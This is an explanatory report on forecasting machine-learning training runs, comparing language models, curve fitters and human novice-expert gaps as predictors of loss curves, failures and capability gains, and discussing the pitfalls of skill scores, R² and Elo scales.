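A developer choosing between runs needs their order, while an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will cross a threshold needs its level. A forecast can be good at one and useless for the other. Suppose three runs now have a loss of 2.90 and will end at 2.70, 2.72 and 2.74:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
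| Actual final loss | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.74 | | |
| Forecast 1 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.54 | 0.20 | Correct |
| Forecast 2 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 0.02 | Reversed |
| Last value | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 0.18 | None |

Forecast 1 identifies the best run but predicts its level slightly less accurately than assuming no change would. Forecast 2 has a skill score of 0.89 on these averages, but a developer who relied on it would continue the worst run.

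### The test on 682 runs

Zhao and colleagues collected 150 pretraining runs, 150 fine-tuning runs and 150 RL runs, mostly from well-documented projects, and added the 232 community runs from Hugging Face. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of each curve together with the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. They compared the answers with those of curve fitters, general forecasting models and predictors trained on past runs. The skill scores of two strong language models and the best curve fitter were:

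| | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning loss | RL (mostly rewards) | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The language models did not clearly beat LC-PFN on pretraining. On the runs that both methods forecast, Claude Opus 5 was ahead by 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. Claude Opus 5 was also the top scorer among 11 models, so its result will be partly due to luck. LC-PFN was given only ten numbers per run and no description of the experiment.

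On RL runs, Claude Opus 5 has a clear advantage, but every method scores low. Rewards are so noisy that it is hard to beat a forecast that just repeats the last value. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning, scored −0.15 because it kept predicting improvements that didn't happen. In about half of its answers, the predicted curve went outside the range of values the run ever reached.

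These RL scores leave out 17 of the 150 runs, in which the logged value never changed after the first 20%. The last-value forecast has no error on those runs, so the ratio of errors is undefined and they can't be scored this way. But leaving them out removes the cases in which the last-value forecast did best.

Most methods lost much of their skill on community runs, largely because of how people log them. Each 2% window of a community run typically contained 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the other sets. Even the best smooth curve fitted to the whole run left 23% of the last-value error on community runs and 9% on the others. When the researchers thinned the well-logged curves and added noise to match the community runs, they reproduced almost all of this difference. The forecasts lost more skill than the best smooth curve did, partly because 92 of the community runs were RL runs, on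 which several language models had practically no skill.

### How the curve fitters compared

The test also shows how much the choice of fitting method matters. Pretraining and fine-tuning are combined here, and the last column gives the average error on Marin's pretraining runs:

| Method | Skill on loss curves | Skill on RL runs | Error on Marin runs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
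| Power law | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Weighted mix of three curves | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Last value | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −0.46 | −0.39 | 0.84 |

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are general forecasting models trained on many kinds of time series, but that training seems to help them little in forecasting loss curves. Weighting candidate curves by how well they fit the visible part of the loss curve didn't solve the problem of choosing between them, since the weighted mix did no better than the power law alone.

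LC-PFN's advantage probably comes from its prior. A least-squares fit to ten noisy points can produce an extreme exponent, whereas LC-PFN gives more weight to shapes that were common among its artificial training curves. It is also less sensitive to noise. On 86 runs with dense logs, shrinking the averaging window from 2% of the run to 0.2% raised the mix's error from 60% to 89% of the last-value error, but LC-PFN's only from 35% to 41%.

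On the RL runs where the researchers tried leaving out the earliest part of the curve, the error of the mix of formulas fell from 137% of the last-value error to 80%. This agrees with the advice from Khatri and colleagues to begin RL fits after the first stretch of training.

### How much of the run has to be visible

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs with different amounts of the curve visible. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the error of a last-value forecast made at 20%:

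| Share of run visible | Last value | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.13 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The language models are most useful very early in training, when the curve alone gives little indication of where it is going. By the halfway point, LC-PFN is just as accurate and takes almost no compute to run. Accuracy improves down each column partly because less of the curve is left to predict.

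The two kinds of method also seem to fail on different runs. On the quarter of loss curves where LC-PFN did best, the two language models had 1.35 and 1.71 times its error. On the remaining runs, they had roughly a quarter to a half less error than LC-PFN. Part of this pattern would appear with any second forecaster, because the researchers sorted the runs by LC-PFN's error, so the best quarter favors runs where LC-PFN was accurate partly by luck.

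### Information that improved the forecasts

Adding finished curves from similar runs to the prompt helped most. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 123 questions, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep. This cut the error on loss curves by 39%. Three runs picked at random made almost no difference, and using a database of only 17 runs cut the error by 10%, which could be chance. Retrieval also made 11% to 16% of the forecasts more than twice as bad.

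This gain doesn't require a language model. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can take other runs' curves and settings as input, had a skill score of 0.82 with the same three neighbours, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the medical pilot studies, much of the skill came from information about how similar curves had continued.

Descriptions and code had a less consistent effect. They reduced Claude Opus 5's error by about a third on pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible curve, and they raised its RL score from 0.33 to 0.43, but on fine-tuning runs it did better with the curve alone. When the researchers replaced a run's description with that of a different run from the same source, the errors of the two GPT-5.6 models they tested hardly changed. Those models apparently used the text to identify the kind of run and got little from it about the particular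 run.

Giving the models more information improved their forecasts more than letting them do more work. The researchers let Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work as agents that could open files, fit curves in Python and search the literature. This cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised the skill score by at most 0.11.

Some of the language models' skill could come from having these public runs in their training data, but a later check makes that unlikely to explain most of it. On 129 newer loss curves from people whose runs weren't in the earlier data, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74. LC-PFN scored 0.64, and an ordinary decision-tree regression trained on past runs scored 0.76.

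### A change that the curve doesn't show yet

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both ordered 36 pairs of runs perfectly from a description of a delayed code change, which is the clearest case of a forecast that can't come from the curve. The pairs come from a sweep in which Zhao and colleagues trained 72 models with 124 million parameters each. In half of the models, the code stopped updating the embeddings from step 150 onwards, after the visible part of the run.

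All 36 pairs test the same change, though, repeated with three learning rates, two cooldown lengths (how long the learning rate falls at the end) and six random seeds. Freezing the embeddings raised the final loss by 0.116 nats, while runs that differed only in their seed varied by about 0.006 nats in one of the researchers' controlled sweeps. A forecaster who knew only that freezing embeddings early does harm would therefore probably have got every pair right. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the increase, 0.098 nats, is more impressive because it was close to the measured value.

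The same sweep contained 33 pairs of runs that differed in cooldown length. Claude Opus 5 ordered 73% of them correctly, while choosing the current leader was correct for 45%. These results support using a language model's general knowledge of training to adjust a forecast for a planned change, but they cover only two kinds of change in the training of one small model.

### Failing runs

A forecast of steady improvement will be wrong if the training run breaks down, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether models could predict failures. They took 100 runs that had failed, for example through a collapse in reward or a jump in loss that never reversed, and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the failing run a higher risk than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.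 When it was 10% away, they did so between 61% and 67% of the time. LC-PFN was no better than guessing at any point.

The researchers then ran the monitors as a developer would, checking each run at up to four points and allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general monitor, a set of decision trees that used statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures. The language models caught between 22% and 36%. A simple threshold on KL divergence (how far the model has moved from its starting version) caught 51%, but the researchers had also used KL divergence to label 38 of the failures.

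The usual training log may not contain much warning. Bergsma and colleagues detected a numerical fault long before the loss visibly rose by comparing the run with a finished reference curve, so a developer with a suitable reference run has a better chance of spotting problems early.

### Progress curves of AI research agents

Zhao and colleagues also applied the test to AI agents that work on a research task, such as improving a program, for a fixed number of hours or attempts. The curve here is the agent's best score so far, which stays flat for long stretches and then jumps when the agent finds something better.

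For a single agent run, no method forecast better than simply repeating the last observed value. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill score of −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and LC-PFN −0.08, all with wide intervals that include zero. The language models tended to predict gains that did not happen. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the task increased its error by 27%.

Several runs of the same task were more informative than one. Given the first 20% of every run on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33, the same as a statistical baseline without a language model. When it ranked 100 tasks by how much the agents would still gain, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. The model's correlation was 0.42 with two runs per task and 0.63 with eight.

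Averaging over runs probably helps because typical progress on a task is more regular than the timing of one agent's next discovery, which is mostly luck. Someone with a budget for more agent runs could use such a ranking to choose tasks, but not to reliably predict what any particular run will achieve.

### What an R² of 0.99 can mean

Scores from another test look far better. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each. They used regression trees trained on other runs to predict each run's final accuracy from its hyperparameters and first five epochs. They report an R² between 0.92 and 0.99 across six combinations of network and dataset.

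R² compares a forecast's squared errors with those of a forecaster who predicts the same average accuracy for every run:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

That baseline is easy to beat here because the researchers deliberately included many settings near the boundary between success and failure. Some networks ended close to the 10% accuracy of guessing, while others learned the task well. For one type of network, ResNet-18, trained on the CIFAR-10 images, the forecasts missed by 3.2 percentage points on average and the baseline by 26.9. The reported errors imply that final accuracies had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so a forecast with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 6 points would have an R² of 0.96.

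Naik and colleagues don't report a last-value forecast, which assumes no further change. That forecast may also have a high R², because a network's accuracy after a third of the training may already be within a few points of its final accuracy. Their result shows that early training separates good settings from bad ones, but not how well the method predicts the remaining gain of a run that is going normally. The R² of 0.96 for ResNet-18 can't be compared with a skill score of 0.70.

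They also recorded how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction and how quickly the parameters grew. Adding these measurements to the loss and accuracy curves raised R² by 0.060 in the best case and by less than 0.005 in the worst. The improvement was consistent, but too small to matter in practice for some networks.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their trees caught 93% of failures after five epochs, which seems to contradict the poor results on failing language-model runs. But most of the ResNet-18 "failures" were runs that finished below a set accuracy, and many such runs are visibly poor from the start. The failures the trees missed were mostly runs that looked reasonable for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed, which are much closer to what Zhao and colleagues were trying to catch.

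The study also gives an example of forecasts that ranked runs well despite missing their actual results by a wide margin. When the researchers applied trees trained on CIFAR-10 to pictures of clothing, the average error for ResNet-18 was 31 points, compared with 4 for trees trained on the clothing data. The transferred trees still distinguished a run in the better half from one in the worse half 92% of the time.

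### Whether elaborate stopping rules are worth it

Developers often use these forecasts to stop poor runs early, and a stopping rule also needs a demanding baseline. Domhan and colleagues measured their savings against searches that stopped no runs early. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) argue in *The unreasonable effectiveness of early discarding after one epoch* that the comparison should be with a rule that makes no forecast and trains every candidate for the same fixed number of epochs.

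In one study, researchers drew 200 random settings for fully connected networks, applied a stopping rule to each, then trained the three best candidates to the end and kept the best one. One of the rules they tested, successive halving, lets a run continue only if it ranks high enough among earlier runs at the same epoch. Others, like Domhan's rule, extrapolate the learning curve, using either a fitted formula or LC-PFN.

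These rules were little or no better than the fixed cutoff, and one epoch was often enough to find settings nearly as good as the best. If a full run takes 100 epochs, training 200 candidates for one epoch and then finishing three of them takes 497 epochs, while finishing all 200 takes 20,000. A more elaborate rule can save only a small part of those 497 epochs.

The fixed cutoff works when the curves of good and bad settings seldom cross after it. Egele and colleagues were surprised by how well it did, because researchers had developed curve extrapolation largely to avoid discarding settings that start slowly. Their finding applies to fairly simple networks. Crossings are more likely when settings change the later part of training, as in the sweep with the delayed code change and different cooldowns.

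Zhao and colleagues found a case where forecasting saved compute. They replayed ten pretraining sweeps with 85 runs in total, stopping each run at 20% of its training and then continuing only the most promising ones. When they continued just the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast would finish best, its final loss differed from the sweep's best by no more than 1% of the sweep's range, on average. To do as well by choosing runs on current loss, they had to continue a quarter of the runs in one group of sweeps and half in the other. The forecasts therefore reduced the training needed by 34% and 43%, respectively. On fine-tuning and RL sweeps, the forecasts were no better than picking the runs that were currently ahead.

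Forecasters' skill scores were only weakly correlated (0.23) with how much compute their choices saved. An error that is the same for every run in a sweep lowers a forecaster's skill score but doesn't change which run it chooses.

### A checklist for judging a forecast

- Find out what the forecast predicts, for what amount of further training, and whether the forecaster recorded it before the result was known.
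- Compare its error with the last-value forecast on the same runs. If the only baseline is an average over all runs, a high score may say nothing about the remaining gain.
- Check whether the method learned from runs in the same sweep or project as the test runs, and whether the new run will have such relatives.
- Look for results on the same kind of curve, with a similar share of the run visible and similarly dense logs. Skill on pretraining loss doesn't carry over to rewards.
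- Count how often results fell inside the stated intervals, and check that the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.
- Match the test to the decision. Choosing between runs requires a correct order, and a safety threshold requires a correct level.
- Ask what happened to failed runs, flat runs and missing answers, since leaving them out can improve a method's score.

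## What the gap between novices and experts says about further training

Forecasters sometimes have no learning curve to extrapolate and know only that a model does a task about as well as a human beginner, and that experienced people do it much better. Suppose beginners find 20% of the faults in a test network, experts find 90%, and a new model finds 25%. It seems reasonable to expect that more training would take the model much of the way to 90%.

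There are good reasons for this inference. A low score alone can't show whether a task is learnable, but the experts' 90% shows that some people can do it and that the test can measure the improvement. If the experts were once like the beginners, they must have improved through experience. The model's low score then seems to come from inexperience, which further training should fix.

### What the inference assumes

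To turn the human gap into a forecast for a model, a forecaster has to accept several claims:

- Practice made the experts better, and they weren't simply better from the start.
- The size of the gap reflects a difference in skill and isn't an accident of how somebody built or scored the test.
- The model fails for the same reasons as beginners.
- The planned training will give the model what practice gave the experts, including feedback on its mistakes.
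- Years of human practice can be converted into an amount of training.

The hardest part of forecasting from the gap between novices and experts is converting human practice time into an amount of model training. If experts needed five years of practice, a model might need five hours of training or might never reach their level, and no measurement of people can distinguish these cases. Without a conversion, the gap can be evidence that the model could improve, but it can't be used to predict how much the model will improve after a given amount of training.

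### Practice and selection

Suppose novices average 40 points on a test and experts average 80. Old records show that the people who became experts averaged 55 when they were novices themselves. The gap then has two parts:

80 − 40 = (80 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 25 + 15

Practice explains 25 points of the 40-point gap between novices and experts. The other 15 are a selection effect, because people who started with lower scores tended to leave the field. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to practice would overestimate its effect by 60%.

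Selection can also make the gap understate how much practice helps. If the most able people leave for better-paid jobs, the experts who remain might have started at 35. Practice would then have added 45 points, which is more than the observed gap.

Even the 25 points apply only to people who stayed. People often give up things they learn slowly, so the average novice would probably have gained less. To measure that, a researcher would have to follow a group from the beginning and keep testing those who quit.

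Psychologists have long disagreed about how much practice matters. In the best-known study, published in 1993, Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violin students at a Berlin music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By 18, the best students had practised for about 7,400 hours, the good ones for about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400. The researchers concluded that much of what people call talent comes from deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve particular weaknesses. But students who found the violin easy may have practised more because it was going well.

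In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies of practice and performance. Differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance at games, about a fifth in music and sport, and 5% or less in education and the professions. Ericsson objected that they had counted activities that didn't meet his definition of deliberate practice, and he calculated a higher share using a stricter definition.

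These percentages measure how much of the variation in performance between people is explained by differences in practice, not how much of the novice-expert gap practice explains. Suppose 100 people each practise for 1,000 hours, and their average score rises from 20 to 80, with final scores ranging from 70 to 90. Practice explains none of the variance in their final scores, because they all did the same amount, yet it produced the entire gain of 60 points. Macnamara's results therefore count against the idea that anyone can become a champion by practising enough. They are much weaker evidence of how far experts have improved since they were beginners, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

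### How the test shapes the gap

The gap between novices and experts may be small because the test is too easy, rather than because there is little to learn. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores on AI benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, qualified annotators with at least a bachelor's degree score 96.8%, so a professional mathematician could beat them by at most 3.2 points.

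Poor feedback can also keep the gap small. A doctor who reads scans but never learns the patients' eventual diagnoses may improve very little in twenty years. A model trained on the same scans together with those diagnoses could improve a great deal, so a forecast based on the human gap would be too low.

Disagreement among the people who write the answer key can hide a real difference in skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

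Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each expert researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so if they agree 53% of the time, q is about 62%. A novice who guesses picks the better proposal 50% of the time, about 12 points less often than a researcher does. But if both are scored by how often they match another researcher's choices, the novice gets 50% and the researcher gets 53%, a gap of only 3 points.

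Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. For judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement was 68%, which on the same assumptions implies a q of 80%. A test with those answers would shrink a real gap of 30 points to 18. The final benchmark uses only clear preferences, and other experts match its answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, scored 60%.

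Finally, the task itself may limit how well anyone can do. No amount of practice helps anyone predict lottery numbers. A forecaster can look for a statistical formula, an instrument or a team that does better than individual experts. If one exists, the experts haven't reached the limit of the task.

The way a test's questions are chosen can also make a gap look large. GPQA-Diamond includes only science questions that specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists didn't. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists human scores of 81.2% for specialists and 21.9% for highly educated people from other fields, who did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Part of this 59-point gap comes from selecting questions this way. When OpenAI recruited its own PhD-level experts, they scored 69.7%.

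### Decades of research and hours of training

The history of AI seems to offer a way to check how quickly machines cross the human range. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, published a series of estimates for different tasks, including more than 30 years for English draughts. Four of the estimates come with details of how the researchers chose the dates:

| Task | Beginner level | Top of the range | Time taken |
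|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006, above the best human rating | About 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017, best in the world | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015, above a trained person | 3 years |

The start dates are the weakest part. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses an unsourced chart that gives a 1957 program an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 800. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is the year the program Rybka, rated 2902, overtook Garry Kasparov, rated 2851. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue's match victory over Kasparov in 1997 would give 40 years, although winning one match doesn't prove the computer was the stronger player.

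*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, because few played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The StarCraft range also starts and ends with different games, since beginners faced the original StarCraft in 1998 and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional at StarCraft II.

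The ImageNet task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people without training, who scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. It sets the trained level at 94.9%, the score of one person who had learned many of the categories and practised on several hundred images. A network passed the untrained median in 2012 with a score of 84.7%, which was still below the best of the five. If the beginner level were set at that best score instead of the median, AI would have taken less than three years to go from the beginner level to the trained level.

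These figures measure calendar time across many different systems, during which computers became faster and researchers invented new methods. Even with better dates, they wouldn't be forecasts of further training. The 1957 chess program was written by hand and didn't learn, so further games wouldn't have improved it.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, shows how different the time for a single training run can be. It was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. With 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of a nine-hour run. AI Impacts estimates its final rating at just below 3500, based on a small chart with unclear labels. In one run, it therefore passed through the whole human range, from below 800 to the record of 2882, and gained about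 another 600 points.

The gap between human beginners and masters didn't indicate where AlphaZero would level off, and it doesn't guarantee that a training run will cross it. The language models that Hwang and colleagues trained on chess stayed far below expert level. The gap was the same in both cases, but the starting network and training method were different.

### How far apart equally trained people would be

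Some people who think about AI progress argue that the range of human ability is much narrower than it looks. People have similar brains, and most of the gap between a chess beginner and a master comes from the master's years of study. Very few people could read or do written arithmetic a thousand years ago, but most adults now can because they went to school. If a random group of people all studied chess equally hard for ten years, they might end up much closer in skill than today's beginners and masters are.

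The psychologist David Wechsler gave an early version of the argument in 1935. He compared roughly the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities measured in physical units or simple counts, and found that the best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst.

If this is right, it supports the inference from novices to experts, because practice would be the main source of the gap between them. It also suggests that the gap between an ordinary trained professional and the best in the world is small, so an AI system that matches the first might soon match the second.

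The main objection is that people also learn at very different speeds. In the studies that Macnamara and colleagues combined, differences in practice left most of the variance in performance unexplained. The task probably matters too. In a trade where there is a fairly low limit to how good the work can be, trained people may end up almost equally good and differ mainly in how long they took to learn. In chess, the best players have far more room to surpass the others. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give randomly chosen people years of equal training.

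An AI system could still have to grow a lot to cross a narrow range of human skill. Suppose the strongest of a group of equally trained Go players would have to give the weakest a ten-stone handicap, and each doubling of a network's size makes it one stone stronger. The network would have to grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, to cross that range. If each doubling were worth two stones, a factor of 32 would be enough. The forecast depends on how much each doubling helps, and that has to be measured on networks.

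### The same gap on different scales

The size of a gap also depends on how a forecaster measures it. An Elo rating gives a player's expected score against any opponent, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. AI Impacts gives typical ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. Two possible tests of chess ability are the expected scores of these players against opponents rated 1500 and 2800:

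| Player | Rating | Score against 1500 | Score against 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| Average player | 1500 | 50% | 0.06% |
| Professional | 2200 | 98.3% | 3.1% |
| Record holder | 2882 | 99.96% | 61.6% |

Against the weaker opponent, professionals outscore beginners by almost 97 points, and the record holder outscores professionals by less than 2. Against the stronger opponent, those gaps are 3 points and 58 points, respectively. Both tests put the players in the same order, but an evaluator who used only the weaker opponent would think that professionals had almost nothing left to learn.

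The same problem arises with percentages. On ImageNet, the median error rate for untrained people was 19%, and the trained person's was 5.1%. That gain can correctly be described as 14 points of accuracy or as making about a quarter as many mistakes. For a system that also starts at 81% accuracy, "a gain half as large as the human one" means reaching 88% on the first scale, but on the second it could mean halving the error rate, which gives 90.5%.

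The gap between novices and experts looks much larger when measured by pay. Epoch AI's *Economics of Superstar AI Researchers* estimates that the best-paid AI researchers may earn more than 100 times as much as a postdoc. This doesn't imply that they are 100 times as skilled, because if one well-chosen training run is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company, even a slightly better chance of choosing it can justify an enormous salary.

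The safest choice is a scale that matches the forecast. Someone forecasting whether a model will beat a 2800-rated opponent should measure people and models against opponents of about that strength, even if the first few models lose nearly every game.

### Contractors and repository maintainers

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) showed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this measure depends strongly on which people do the tasks. They compared how employees who maintained one of METR's code repositories and outside contractors handled real issues (requests for changes) from it. They also gave the issues to AI models, and a maintainer scored every solution from 0 to 1.

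Contractor times are available for four pieces of work:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o score | o1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Change how a statistical program weights runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 |

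The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. On the statistical task, the contractor's work scored only 0.25, so the ratio understates the difference there. In the third row, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

Most of the gap between these contractors and the maintainers probably comes from the maintainers' knowledge of this particular code. The contractors had to look up the tools it used, which the maintainers already knew. The contractors weren't novice programmers, since they came from a pool of skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

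The models' success rates were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. But Kwa and colleagues found that the models failed in a different way from the contractors. The models usually knew the tools and techniques, and had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Training on more public code might therefore help them little with this work. Fine-tuning on the repository's history, or giving the models better access to it, might help more.

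The table also suggests that the gap between novices and experts may predict little about how much a model's score improves. Contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on three of the tasks, but despite these similar gaps, the score between GPT-4o and o1 rose by 0.53 on one task, rose by 0.85 on another and fell by 0.02 on the third. GPT-4o and o1 are different models and ran with different supporting software, so these changes don't measure the effect of further training, and three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

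The time horizon depends on whose task times are used. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, using times from outside professionals for most of the longer tasks. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, the same performance would correspond to a horizon of 6 to 22 minutes, but four examples can't establish that they are.

Motivation can also distort human scores. When the researchers calculated a time horizon for their human testers the same way as for models, it was only about 1.5 hours, although the testers could be paid for up to 8 hours per task. The payment scheme had made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on. A gap between such testers and an expert would partly reflect differences in effort.

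### Human tiers on the ECI scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates one capability score for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark, so that the scores explain the results as well as possible. The researchers entered each group of people as if it were another model:

| Group | Capability score | Date the best models reached it |
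|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81. The dates come from a straight line through the leading models' scores, which rises one point in about 15 months. Because the line is straight, equal gaps in score always take equal times. The line describes successive models and doesn't show what further training would have done for any of them.

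The human scores are much less certain than they look in the table. Most groups have only two to four results each. The top tier's two results are both 90%, one from a leading player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and one from a three-time Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on hard competition problems. The forecast's 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' score. If that score is wrong by half a point, the forecast date moves by about seven months.

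To get this order, the researchers also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA. Most people find these easy, but AI systems used to score poorly on them. When the researchers included them, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. This happened because the average humans had taken mostly common-sense tests, which the method rated as difficult based on the models' low scores, while the experts had taken mostly science tests.

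The method assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for people and models. Where they don't, the novice-expert gap on the scale can even become negative. The human tiers are useful for comparing models with particular groups on technical tests. In a forecast of further training, they provide a familiar target, but how fast models approach it has to be estimated from data on the models.

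### The spread in research taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies the human range to levels that no person has reached. It forecasts when AI systems will automate AI research and how quickly they will improve after that. An important quantity in the model is research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from their results.

The model defines some milestones as multiples of the gaps in skill between humans. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher at an AI project by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. An artificial superintelligence is better than the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between those humans and the median professional.

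The meaning of "twice the gap" depends on the scale. By default, the model gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times as much taste as the median researcher. If the gap is measured in standard deviations, and each one multiplies taste by the same factor, then moving twice the gap above the 99.9th percentile means multiplying by 3.7 twice more. The AI researcher then has 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste. If the gap is measured in units of the median researcher's taste, it is 2.7, and adding twice that to 3.7 gives only 9.1 times the median. The model uses standard deviations, but it sets an upper limit on taste, which reduces the gains at very high levels.

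The human spread doesn't determine how fast an AI system will move along this scale. A separate setting in the model controls how much taste improves as effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows. AI Futures Project lists the speed of this improvement among the main influences on how long it takes to go from automated coding to an AI that matches the best human researcher. It also says that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

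The forecasting model therefore has an explicit setting for converting differences between humans into gains from AI training, which critics can change to see how the forecast responds. Measuring how research taste improves between checkpoints of the same AI system would give better evidence for that setting than estimating more precisely how much human researchers differ.

### What a direct test would involve

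None of these comparisons tests whether tasks with a larger novice-expert gap also offer larger gains from training an AI system. A researcher could test this by choosing many tasks and measuring the same people before and after practice, including those who give up. They would then train a separate copy of the same model on each task, with the same amount of compute, and compare the copies' gains with the people's gains.

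A model that scores 10% has more room to improve than one that scores 90%, so a correlation between human and AI gains might reflect only that difference. To pass the test, the gap between novices and experts would have to improve on a forecast based on the model's current score alone. On tasks where AI agents had already begun to make progress, it would also have to add predictive value to the statistical and language-model rankings that Zhao and colleagues tested.

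It would also need many tasks. If a study of 20 tasks found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers both a nearly useless predictor and a very good one. With 100 tasks, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. Following people through months of practice on 100 tasks would be expensive, so a first study might use skills that people can learn in a few hours, such as unfamiliar puzzles or simple computer games. Its results might not apply to professions that take years to learn.

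## How human practice differs from training by gradient descent

People and neural networks both improve quickly at first and then level off, and researchers have fitted power laws to both kinds of learning curve. Some features of human curves reappear when networks learn, but the speed and the ceiling usually don't, so how long people keep improving at a task may not predict how long a model will. The power law, the best-known law of human practice, may not even describe individual people.

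### The power law of practice

The law relates T, the time a person takes to do a task, to N, the number of times the person has done it:

T = B·N^(−a)

Under the power law of practice, a person's time on the Nth attempt at a task is B × N^(−a), where B is the time taken on the first attempt. If a is 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the best-known case for this law in 1981, and *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) tried to explain it with a computer model.

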